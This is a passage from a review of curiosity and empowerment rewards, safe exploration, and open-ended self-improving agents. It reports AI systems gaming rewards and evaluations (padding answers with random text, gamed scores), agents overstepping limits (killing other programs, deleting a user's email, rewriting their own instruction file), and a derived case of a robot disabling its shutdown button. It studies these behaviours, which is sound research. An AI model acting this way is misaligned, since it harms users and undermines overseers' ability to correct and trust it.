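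*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a demanding test for penalties of this kind. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them. It can also disturb a pattern just by going near it, because no cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent. Simple starting patterns can develop chaotically, so a small change can keep spreading long after the agent has left.

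In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns had no effect on the score. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode with the positions they would have had if the agent had never acted.

The experiment used a single additional goal with no obvious meaning. The agent first acted at random to collect 100,000 observations. A neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the reward for this goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue the goal before starting on the task with the penalty. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone.

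| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a still world | Higher | 28% as large |
| Build among more green cells | Lower | 63% as large |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% as large |
| Build where new cells appear at random | 111% as large | 39% as large |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in the second and third tasks. But where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no task reward and wandered erratically. The simpler penalty also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing.

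How much AUP helped depended on its settings and on which worlds the researchers generated. In a separate set of trials on the first task, AUP with its standard settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. A larger λ made the agent more cautious, and beyond a certain point the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight additional goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain it.

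No published experiment appears to combine AUP with a curiosity reward. An agent with both would weigh the information it expects to gain against the penalty for side effects. If the curiosity reward is 0.1 per bit and the penalty for knocking over the vase is 0.3, the agent would leave the vase standing when knocking it over yields 1 bit, worth 0.1, but would knock it over for 4 bits, worth 0.4.

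Another obstacle is that AUP affects the policy the agent learns but doesn't rule out serious mistakes during training, as Turner and colleagues point out. A curious agent explores most during training, and it heads for unfamiliar places, where its estimates of Qᵢ are likely to be poor.

AUP would conflict even more directly with an empowerment reward. Its penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, and *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that this discourages an agent from amassing power. It could discourage the agent in the earlier heating example from locking out its housemate, because that would make the agent's own heating goals easier to achieve. But the formula doesn't measure the housemate's control, so if the heating were of no use for any of the agent's additional goals, locking the housemate out would incur no penalty.

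*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. For example, AUP penalises a robot for clearing a blocked doorway because this increases the robot's own options.

### Exploring within hard limits

A penalty sets a price on damage, and a large enough reward can cover the price. A constraint is meant to rule out that exchange. The usual form gives the agent a separate cost signal, such as 1 for each collision, and asks for the policy that

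maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the safety budget. If the agent keeps to the constraint, no amount of curiosity reward can pay for a cost above d.

An agent usually learns what is dangerous by exploring, which can itself be dangerous. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with policies already known to be safe. The agent learns a world model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and it earns an intrinsic reward for going where that uncertainty is high. It may use only policies that would stay within the safety limit in every world consistent with its data. As it learns, it rules out some dangerous possibilities and can safely use more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and pursues the task.

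In this arrangement, curiosity contributes to safety, because an agent that pursues only task reward may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. The curiosity reward also measures uncertainty about the rules of the world separately from random noise, at least when the model is well calibrated. As and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than earlier methods on standard tests, including tasks where the agent saw only images.

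SOOPER, a successor from January 2026, is a stronger argument for combining curiosity with a constraint. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy learned from existing data or a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the costs it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the costs that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. It takes the action if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

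For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has already used 0.4. Ignoring discounting, it can take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5, which brings the total to 0.9, but not one with an estimated future cost of 0.7, which would bring it to 1.1. Uncertainty raises the estimate, so the agent can't enter a poorly understood situation merely because its best guess is that nothing will go wrong.

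The agent does much of its exploring inside the learned world model, where it can try dangerous actions without damaging anything. Intrinsic rewards direct it towards what the model hasn't yet learned. An imagined episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control where it can safely do better.

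Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent stays within budget in every episode, including those early in training. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly with the agent's actions, that the noise is bell-shaped and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The budget limits expected cost, so the guarantee permits some damage unless d is zero. In simulated tasks, SOOPER outperformed other safe exploration methods in both safety and reward, and the researchers also tested it on real hardware.

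Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a curiosity bonus. Their agent enforces its safety constraints across a set of sampled models of the world and explores by constraining its uncertainty. They prove that it stays safe with high probability during learning, under similar assumptions, and also report tests on a real robot. This suggests that some designers may not need to reward curiosity.

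Writing a constraint into the objective doesn't ensure that a trained agent will obey it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares methods for preventing falls while an agent learns to move. On a task with the four-legged robot Go1, one widely used constrained method had an average cost of 0.96 per episode, about 19 times the limit of 0.05. It fell more often than an agent with no constraint and earned a tenth as much reward. On an easier task, the constrained methods kept to their limits. The paper's own method uses a recovery policy to intervene during an episode, and it had the fewest falls on Go1. These results aren't about curiosity, but a curious agent would face the same problem if its algorithm only corrected violations afterwards.

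How an agent explores also affects how easily it can stay within a limit. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that rewarding random actions is a poor choice for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements, and proposes rewarding unfamiliar observations instead. An agent can move carefully while seeking unfamiliar places, but if it is rewarded for moving randomly, being careful reduces its reward.

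Constraints protect only against harms that the cost signal includes. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a system that teaches a physical robot varied skills while keeping it within safe states that people define by hand. Those limits can rule out falling because someone thought of it beforehand. A designer could in principle use a bystander's loss of empowerment as the cost, but the assistant would need to measure that loss accurately and have a safe policy to start from. Cohen and colleagues' experiments also relied on prior knowledge, because the mentor knew where the traps were.

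### Using human judgement

An agent rewarded for learning progress could keep earning reward by memorising one telephone directory after another, without learning anything that people care about. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a foundation model, a large model trained on human writing and other data, to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. The idea is that such a model has learned what people find interesting, which would be hard to write as a formula.

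*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses the model to invent tasks and write the code for the worlds in which agents attempt them. The whole archive of earlier tasks would not fit into the model's input, so the generator receives only a small group of related ones. A second step therefore compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive. The model classifies the task as interestingly new or not, using criteria such as whether it is surprising, diverse or worthwhile. Its designers added this check partly because recognising a good idea is often easier than producing one.

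A filter like this could reject a thousand slightly different screens of static, which a simple novelty reward would favour. But filtering for interest is a weak safeguard against damage, because explosions and car crashes interest people, and a model trained on human writing is likely to predict that. The filter also only selects which tasks an agent attempts, so it doesn't control what else the agent breaks while attempting them. A designer would need to ask the model separately whether a task is harmful.

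Other methods ask people directly what they prefer. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses these preferences to guide an agent that is learning a variety of skills. In one simulated room, the agent was meant to move around without entering hazardous areas. In most of the environments, the agent learned skills that matched human values in every run. When the researchers reversed the sign of the weight on the preferences, the method could find skills that went against them. A mistake in this setting could therefore lead the agent to learn the behaviour that the preferences were meant to prevent.

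It is hard to state a preference between behaviours when many kinds are acceptable, since running need not be better than jumping. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) asks people to label what the agent is doing instead. The agent first explores a variety of behaviours and then requests labels, which direct it towards meaningful skills. Labels are easier to give than comparisons here, but a label such as "running" doesn't record what the agent collided with.

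### Limiting energy

Belikov has proposed but not yet run an experiment to test his suggestion that limited energy could stop an agent from flipping a rewarding switch forever. Resources would be too scarce for the agent to keep repeating the same behaviour.

The effect would depend on which actions use energy. Watching static takes little effort, so a small energy penalty for movement might even encourage it. Scarcity could also give the agent a reason to take energy from others, which would replace a harmless obsession with competition. An experiment would therefore need to measure the effects on other agents as well as whether the first one leaves its switch.

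### Remedies and the four kinds of disorder

The table shows which remedies researchers have tested against each kind of disorder. "Tested" means that an experiment with an intrinsic reward examined that kind of disorder directly, whether or not the remedy worked. "Partly" means that the evidence is indirect or comes from agents without an intrinsic reward. For comparison, the table also includes the noise-resistant signals and the joint empowerment objective from earlier experiments.

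| Remedy | Seeking randomness | Producing randomness | Disturbing surroundings | Reducing others' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-resistant curiosity | Tested | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Surprise minimisation | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial surprise | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Adaptive surprise | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Regularity with disagreement | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested |
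| Attainable utility preservation | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| Curiosity under hard constraints | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| Models of human interest | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Energy limits | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Joint empowerment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested |

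## What has been measured in language-model agents

Many AI agents now in use run on language models rather than the small networks that researchers trained in mazes and Atari games. A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the agent acts by writing text that a program turns into clicks, commands or moves. There are three separate questions about these agents: whether developers train them to seek novelty or empowerment, whether they act as if they were curious or wanted control, and whether the training or the behavior does any harm. An agent might act curious without ever having had a curiosity reward, because its model learned from text in which people write a great deal about curiosity.

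### Novelty bonuses in training

After initial training on text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the task reward comes only at the end. Models trained this way tend to settle on a narrow range of solutions early in training.

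Researchers have tried training language models with the reward bonuses that helped agents explore games. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists adaptations of random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and visit counts, and notes that nobody has compared the methods on a shared benchmark.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for writing a solution that it considered improbable:

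B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and π is the model's probability of writing each token. This bonus resembles the surprisal reward for games, but it measures the model's choices instead of the world's response to them. A model can therefore increase its bonus just by choosing tokens at random, whereas an agent rewarded for surprisal gains nothing just by acting at random. A model that chose every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would average 15.6 bits per token, more than it could get from any sensible text.

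Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward because a model might otherwise write surprising but poor text to earn it. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is a quarter of the reward's size, a wrong answer earns at most −0.75 with the bonus included.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, averaged 48.2 on four sets of maths problems without the bonus and 50.6 with it. The best result came from removing the bonus abruptly partway through training. When its weight stayed constant, the average was 48.2 again, and the randomness of the model's output kept fluctuating instead of settling. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that gradually disappeared without it.

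*Count Counts* (2025) rewards lines of reasoning that the model has rarely produced, and reports significantly better results on reasoning benchmarks. Any count depends on which solutions are treated as the same. When Dai and colleagues grouped solutions by a numerical summary of their content, most ended up in the same few groups, so the counts revealed little. *ExTra* (2026) measures the distance between such summaries instead of counting.

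### Correct answers followed by nonsense

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports the clearest side effect. The researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diverse responses. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score without affecting the task reward.

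The researchers then multiplied the diversity reward by a measure of how similar the response was to the question. The model still answered correctly and added random text, but the text was now superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a separate model judged the quality of the whole response.

This is direct evidence that a reward for variety can make a language model produce randomness, much as Belikov's imaginary robot fills its notebook with gibberish. The task reward was partly responsible because it depended only on the answer. A cap like the one Dai and colleagues use would limit the reward for such padding but would not remove the incentive, since adding nonsense after a correct answer would still not lower the task reward.

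Other researchers have taken precautions against similar behaviour. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems, diverse answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. Its method caps the diversity reward, reduces its weight over time and gives it only for correct solutions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct solutions. Its bonus depends on the most surprising tokens in a solution, as measured by a frozen copy of the model, so the standard of novelty stays the same throughout training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), by contrast, includes a penalty to stop a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating its curiosity reward.

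These precautions show where researchers expect trouble, but they do not show how often it happens. The experiments used reasoning problems, mostly in maths, and do not establish that companies train their widely used assistants with such bonuses.

### Whether the bonuses create curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. It sets four conditions for a curious agent. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes while acting, and choose actions partly because they are likely to improve its predictions. It must also keep what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its context, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Open-ended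 curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

The bonus Dai and colleagues use fails the first condition because it measures how unusual the model's own text is. Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference between chance exploration and curiosity with an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores by chance might think of many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each predicts for the available experiments, and run the most informative one.

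One objection is that a language model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the observations leave its context. Reinforcement learning makes lasting changes to the model, but usually between episodes, too late to guide what the agent investigates next.

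AutoDiscovery and WorldLLM are partial exceptions. AutoDiscovery rewards an agent for experiments that change its belief in a hypothesis, which is close to rewarding information gain. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language and chooses actions using the errors in its predictions. It worked better with plain prediction error than with learning progress, so an agent of this kind might be vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

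If Amayuelas and colleagues are right, most language-model agents have no trained incentive to watch static. But an agent can cause disorder without being curious by their definition. The model that padded its maths answers with random text, for example, was not trying to learn about its environment.

### Scores for curiosity and power-seeking

Researchers can also study what a model chooses without examining how it works. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for several motives that might conflict with what people want. Five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 14 billion to 397 billion parameters. The others were MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-k2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

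The researchers defined curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and power-seeking as an effort to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend. They measured each with two sets of questions.

| Motive | Items | What the model receives | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 200 | An ambiguous request | Asking a clarifying question |
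| Curiosity | 150 | A multiple-choice question about exploring something unknown at a cost to safety | Choosing to explore |
| Power-seeking | 1,000 | A multiple-choice question with no obvious task to complete | Choosing the option that seeks power |
| Power-seeking | 400 | A task to plan over several turns, under increasing pressure | Planning to gather resources or power, especially early on |

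Each motive's score is the average of its two sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for sycophancy and pro-AI bias, on which many models scored around 0.5 or higher. Power-seeking scores fell in between and varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3 on either curiosity or power-seeking.

The curiosity score averages how often a model asks what an ambiguous request means, which is usually helpful, and how often it accepts a safety risk to satisfy curiosity, which is not. A score of 0.2 could come from a model that asks for clarification 40% of the time and never takes the risky option, or from one that never asks and takes the risky option 40% of the time. A low score still limits how often the model can have chosen risky exploration, which at 0.2 is at most 40% of the time.

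The power-seeking items have a different weakness, which is that they record only what a model says it would choose or plan and give it no opportunity to gain power. They are useful for comparing models, but a model might act differently when it has real tools.

Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, where the model works through a problem at length before answering. Extended reasoning raised the average score across five motives by 18% to 33% and had the largest effect on bias in favour of AI. The average also includes self-preservation and sycophancy, so the increase does not show that reasoning makes models more curious.

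### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Its method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from records of what the agent saw and did, and does not require the agent's goal as an input.

Counting outcomes works badly with text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same place in different words. EELMA first converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Then, given a set that includes observations from other runs, it learns to identify the one that came later in the same run. It does this once with the agent's action as input and once without. The more the action helps, the more influence the agent had. For example, if a page appears 25% of the time overall but always follows a certain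 click, that click scores log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits.

In small text games where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. An agent that could push boxes around had more effective empowerment than one shut in by boxes it could not move, which had very little. Without an instruction to reason before acting, the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

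The researchers then tested agents on simulated websites. In one experiment, they removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before it could do its assigned work. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated effective empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative even though true effective empowerment can't. Most of the difference came from the password, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

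Song and colleagues present this as a case study in detecting power-seeking. A monitor might well use such scores to notice when an agent gains access to something important. But the agent had to log in to do its job, and nothing rewarded it for empowerment. The score shows that the login increased the agent's influence, not that the agent wanted influence for its own sake.

High empowerment scores also came from less useful behaviour. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one Qwen model left for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. This raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where all three models did very badly, the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands. Each invalid command could produce a different error message, so the agents scored well for controlling something worthless, as Belikov's agent did with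 its switch. If developers used this estimate as a training reward, they might get agents that collect error messages. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely.

### Thirty hours without a task

A language-model agent can also behave in a curious way without being given a task or a reward. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island, for 30 hours. The agents used Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding assistant. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island and the agent's context were reset every hour, but the agent kept its own notes.

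The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with the cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high, compared it with throws from the ground at the same speed, and recorded the result. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed such high throws. Some agents spent time doing nothing, answering each automatic request to continue with a single full stop.

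Cloos and colleagues gave the agents no reward, but they did give each one a file describing it as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. The instructions also included advice not to waste time endlessly replying to the automatic requests. The model's own habits therefore can't be separated from the effects of its instructions in the 13 main runs. To test how much depended on the file, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a shorter prompt.

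The activities don't look much like those of an agent that maximises surprise. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never climbed onto a raised platform. An agent maximising surprise would have had more reason to keep throwing things, because it is harder to predict where they will land. The language model had learned from human writing, which may explain why the agents often chose activities people would recognise as play.

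The agents left some mess behind. One threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Another left 25 blocks scattered across a plain after throwing the rock, which creates new cubes when it hits something hard enough. But nobody else lived on the island, and everything was back in place within the hour. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have been more careful with things other people needed.

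The agents benefited later from what they had learned. In a one-hour test, agents with 30 hours of experience put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without experience. When the researchers erased the trick of making cubes with the rock from one agent's notes, its average dropped from six towers to two.

These results are relevant to the claim that current agents lack curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing whether an agent keeps what it learns by clearing its context, then checking how accurate its predictions are with and without its stored notes. Cloos and colleagues ran a similar test but measured task success instead of prediction accuracy. Their agents also made and tested predictions about the island. Whether the agents chose actions because they expected to learn from them has not been tested. A proper test would offer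 an agent equally useful actions that differ in how much it would learn from them.

### Harm in the course of assigned work

None of these studies measured harm caused by a novelty or empowerment reward. Huang and colleagues did record a loss of control for others in a simulation where Gemini 3 Pro had to train a classifier on a shared computer that was short of memory. The model shut down other programs to free memory. Its instructions had described shutdowns as a common way to compete for resources, and it needed the memory for its task, so the case is weak evidence that agents seek control as an end in itself. The overreach by AI agents reported in 2026 also occurred while the agents were pursuing assigned tasks, so it is not evidence that a drive for novelty causes harm.

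## The argument about open-ended agents

Another argument is that open-ended agents, which developers are only beginning to build, would be dangerous because of the same property that makes them useful.

### Novel and learnable

The argument relies on a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and learns to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

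novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artefact, but if they stop learning, there will always be later artefacts that they find harder to predict.

Open-endedness is different from raw surprise. The random eight-channel screen gives a surprise-seeking agent 3 bits of surprise per press forever, but it is not open-ended. Once the observer knows that all channels are equally likely, the expected error stays at 3 bits, so later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also consider a noisy television with a remote control that switches it to a new, arbitrary pattern of randomness. Each switch may bring something new, but the television is not learnable because past patterns don't help the observer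 predict later ones.

However, the definition does not exclude all noise. Suppose a system tosses a coin at every step and publishes the full record of tosses so far. After t steps, an observer knows the first t entries of the record for step T and has to guess the rest, so ℓ(t, T) = T − t bits. The error grows with T and shrinks with t, which makes the system open-ended even though it produces only a growing list of random results. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's measure of error determine what is interesting, so someone who doesn't care about coin tosses can choose a measure that ignores them. But then whether a system counts as open-ended depends largely on that choice, just as a curiosity reward depends on what the world model has to predict.

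Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an aerospace student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, to whom they are not new. It depends on the time span too. AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion possible task variants in a 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

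Open-endedness describes what a system produces, not what it is rewarded for. A system can be open-ended without any curiosity or empowerment objective, and experiments on those objectives are then relevant to it only if something else in the system has a similar effect.

### A program that rewrites itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report results from one attempt at an open-ended system. They started with a simple coding agent and let it edit its own program. The agent could change its tools and how it used its language model, but the model itself stayed the same. Each new version attempted a set of programming tasks. If it still worked and could still edit code, it joined an archive of earlier versions, any of which could become the parent of the next one.

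A version's chance of becoming a parent was roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working offspring it already had. Taken literally, this rule would make a version that scored 30% and had one working offspring three times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 50% and had five. The search therefore selected for benchmark scores as well as variety.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best version on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed it. Progress was weaker when the researchers kept only the latest working version or had the original agent make all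 the changes. In a separate test, an agent produced by the system gamed its evaluation.

The pressure to raise a score explains this kind of gaming well enough, so the gaming is not good evidence that a search for variety causes trouble. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

A successor described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Across five runs in each setting, its median score on designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but reached only 0.116 without the archive. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the system learned to answer in the required format. The improvement procedures learned on these two tasks also helped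 with a third, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems.

The researchers say these results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks and evaluation method stayed fixed, which limits how long the system can keep finding new things that its scores would reward. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using a measure of a version's whole line of descendants. In all three systems, performance still strongly influences which versions reproduce.

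### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman made the safety argument earlier, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They separate what a designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the designer usually rewards the desired result directly, for example by rewarding an image classifier for accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions that might lead to something good, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy. This indirectness leaves room for creativity but makes the resulting agents harder to control.

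Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. They think this gap has been largely good, since much of what people value, including justice and creativity, would disappear if everyone tried only to maximise reproduction. An agent that departs from its training incentives might therefore turn out better or worse than one that follows them. Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were meant to address. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

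Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, make a more urgent case. Its main steps are:

1. An open-ended agent keeps producing things that people cannot predict, so nobody can check in advance that they will all be safe.
2. The agent has no fixed objective, so its values can drift away from those its designers intended.
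3. Guidance and safeguards become outdated as the agent and its surroundings change, so people can lose effective control.
4. Developers should therefore deal with these risks before they deploy such agents, especially where failures could be severe or irreversible.

Sheth and colleagues do not want broad limits on open-ended research, and they accept that open-ended methods can help find weaknesses in other AI systems. The dispute is over how much danger comes from open-endedness itself.

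### Unpredictable output

The definition of open-endedness implies growing unpredictability only for an observer who stops learning. In the coin-toss example, forecasting the record 100 steps ahead always leaves 100 bits of uncertainty, but forecasting the next record never leaves more than 1 bit. People who keep watching need not fall further behind unless the artefacts become too complex for them to learn from. The system would then no longer meet the definition of open-endedness for them.

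Unpredictable output need not be harmful. A record of coin tosses, for example, is harmless. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of safety certification as a case where an artefact in the near future has an acceptable expected harm but a later one does not. This could happen, but novelty and learnability don't guarantee it. People can therefore learn little from a single inspection before deployment about what an agent will produce much later.

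Experiments with curious agents give this premise mixed support. Some agents behaved in ways nobody had planned. Pong rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, and an agent in a maze fired its weapon until it ran out of ammunition. But many of the agents became monotonous once trained. One drove in and out of the same maze, and another went back and forth between two rooms. These habits were hard to foresee from the reward but easy to predict after watching the agent for a while. An open-ended agent would have to keep producing new behaviour, which these agents failed to do.

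The theory of effective empowerment supports the argument more directly, because the empowerment objective rewards an agent for being unpredictable to outsiders who can't see its choices. However, the empowerment experiments did not measure how well people could predict the agents.

### Drifting values

Most of the curious agents had a fixed reward formula throughout training, so their behaviour is not evidence that values drift. The formula matched the designer's aim poorly from the start. Even so, the trouble sometimes appeared late enough that an early safety check could have missed it. The agent that fired its weapon explored reasonably well early in training, and the agents that danced with skulls did so after they had collected all the points they could get reliably.

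Studies of self-improving agents are closer to what Sheth and colleagues have in mind, and their results are mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared successive versions of an agent on 38 test cases outside the tasks used for selection. The original agent gamed its score in 55% of the cases, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%. Selection had never measured this tendency, so it changed without anyone selecting for it, though for the better.

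An experiment in *SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse in agents that repeatedly optimised a piece of code. The share of cases in which the score improved without a gain in real performance rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The results may differ because these agents kept optimising the same score, whereas the other study selected new versions of an agent and tested them on different work. Neither experiment used a curiosity or empowerment reward.

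More specifically, an agent can drift because of what it keeps in memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows that an agent can succeed at a task in an unsafe way, save the method as a skill and reuse it later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related problem with archives, where a version scored under earlier requirements can rank above others that are correct under the current ones. An archive that preserves useful variety can therefore also preserve mistakes. The damage is not inevitable, since *Practice Makes Unsafe* also reports a safeguard that blocks the spread of unsafe skills, and a version of it that reduces usefulness only slightly.

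Some developers take the risk seriously. According to heise's *AIs that program themselves*, Sakana AI, where some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers work, has founded a laboratory for self-improving AI. The risks it lists for its work include drift, undesirable shortcuts, and changes that pass benchmarks but fail in practice.

### Losing control of the agent

Sheth and colleagues take several of their examples from OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a person's real accounts. In one reported case, an agent was working through a user's email when its software compressed its memory and discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

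People lost control in both cases, but neither shows that a drive for novelty was responsible. The agent that deleted email was carrying out its task after losing a safety rule. The cases are good reasons to put safeguards on any agent that runs for a long time and can change its own instructions, whether or not it is open-ended.

Sheth and colleagues worry about people losing control over the agent, but the empowerment experiments mostly concern a different kind of control. In Disempower-Grid, the small world with movable boxes, bystanders lost control over their surroundings. They had no means of correcting the assistant, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have resisted correction. Heitzig and Potham's work is more relevant because they derive cases in which a robot disables a button that would destroy it. But that robot has a definite objective, and the result was calculated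 rather than observed in a trained agent.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They don't prove this, but give the example of OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its collection of add-on skills. This shows that a popular project's security didn't keep up with its growth, which can happen with any software. Experiments with SOOPER, which combines curiosity with a cautious fallback policy, are evidence against a strict trade-off, because it outperformed other safe exploration methods on both safety and reward. However, those experiments had fixed tasks and known dangers, which may not be true for an open-ended agent.

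Designers also keep some control by deciding what the system can't change. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor its successor in the main *Hyperagents* experiments could alter how the researchers evaluated new versions or chose parents. The archive records which version produced which change, so people can trace a problem to its source. But *Hyperagents* includes preliminary work on letting the system improve how it chooses parents. If developers hand over more of these decisions, the concern about control will become harder to dismiss.

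### Curiosity as a safety plan

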